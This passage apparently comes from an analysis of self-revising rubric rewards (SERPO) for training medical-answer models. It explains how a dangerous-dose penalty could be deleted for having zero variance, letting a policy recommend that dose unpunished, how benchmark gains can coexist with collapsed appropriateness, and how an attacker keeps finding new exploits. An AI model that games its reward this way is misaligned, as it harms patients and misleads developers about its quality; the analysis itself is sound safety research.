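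Agreement is the share of pairs that the criterion ranks in the same order as the archive, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order, with negative values set to zero. The usefulness score also sets the criterion's weight in the reward. A criterion that stays among the least useful for three rounds in a row is deleted.

If no archived answer recommends a dangerous dose, a penalty for recommending one gives every answer the same score. The scores have zero variance, so the penalty's usefulness is also zero, and *SERPO* may delete it. The policy could then start recommending the dose without losing reward. The system could propose the penalty again, but only if the current rubric happened to rank the dangerous answers below the others.

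*SERPO* raised HealthBench scores by up to 20.6 points over the untrained models, which shows that a policy can learn a great deal from revised rubrics without reference answers. But the policy trained on summed criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gained on HealthBench while its appropriateness collapsed, so a higher HealthBench score is weak evidence that revision prevents hacking. The training score is even less informative, because it can rise when the criteria get easier. A developer needs a separate test that stays the same throughout the run to tell whether the policy has improved.

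Revising the rubric also doesn't eliminate exploits, since RRI's attacker usually found a new one after a repair. Each repair depends on a model identifying what is wrong with an answer. If the model can't identify giving bicarbonate and calcium in the same drip as an error, no revision of the rubric will penalize that advice.
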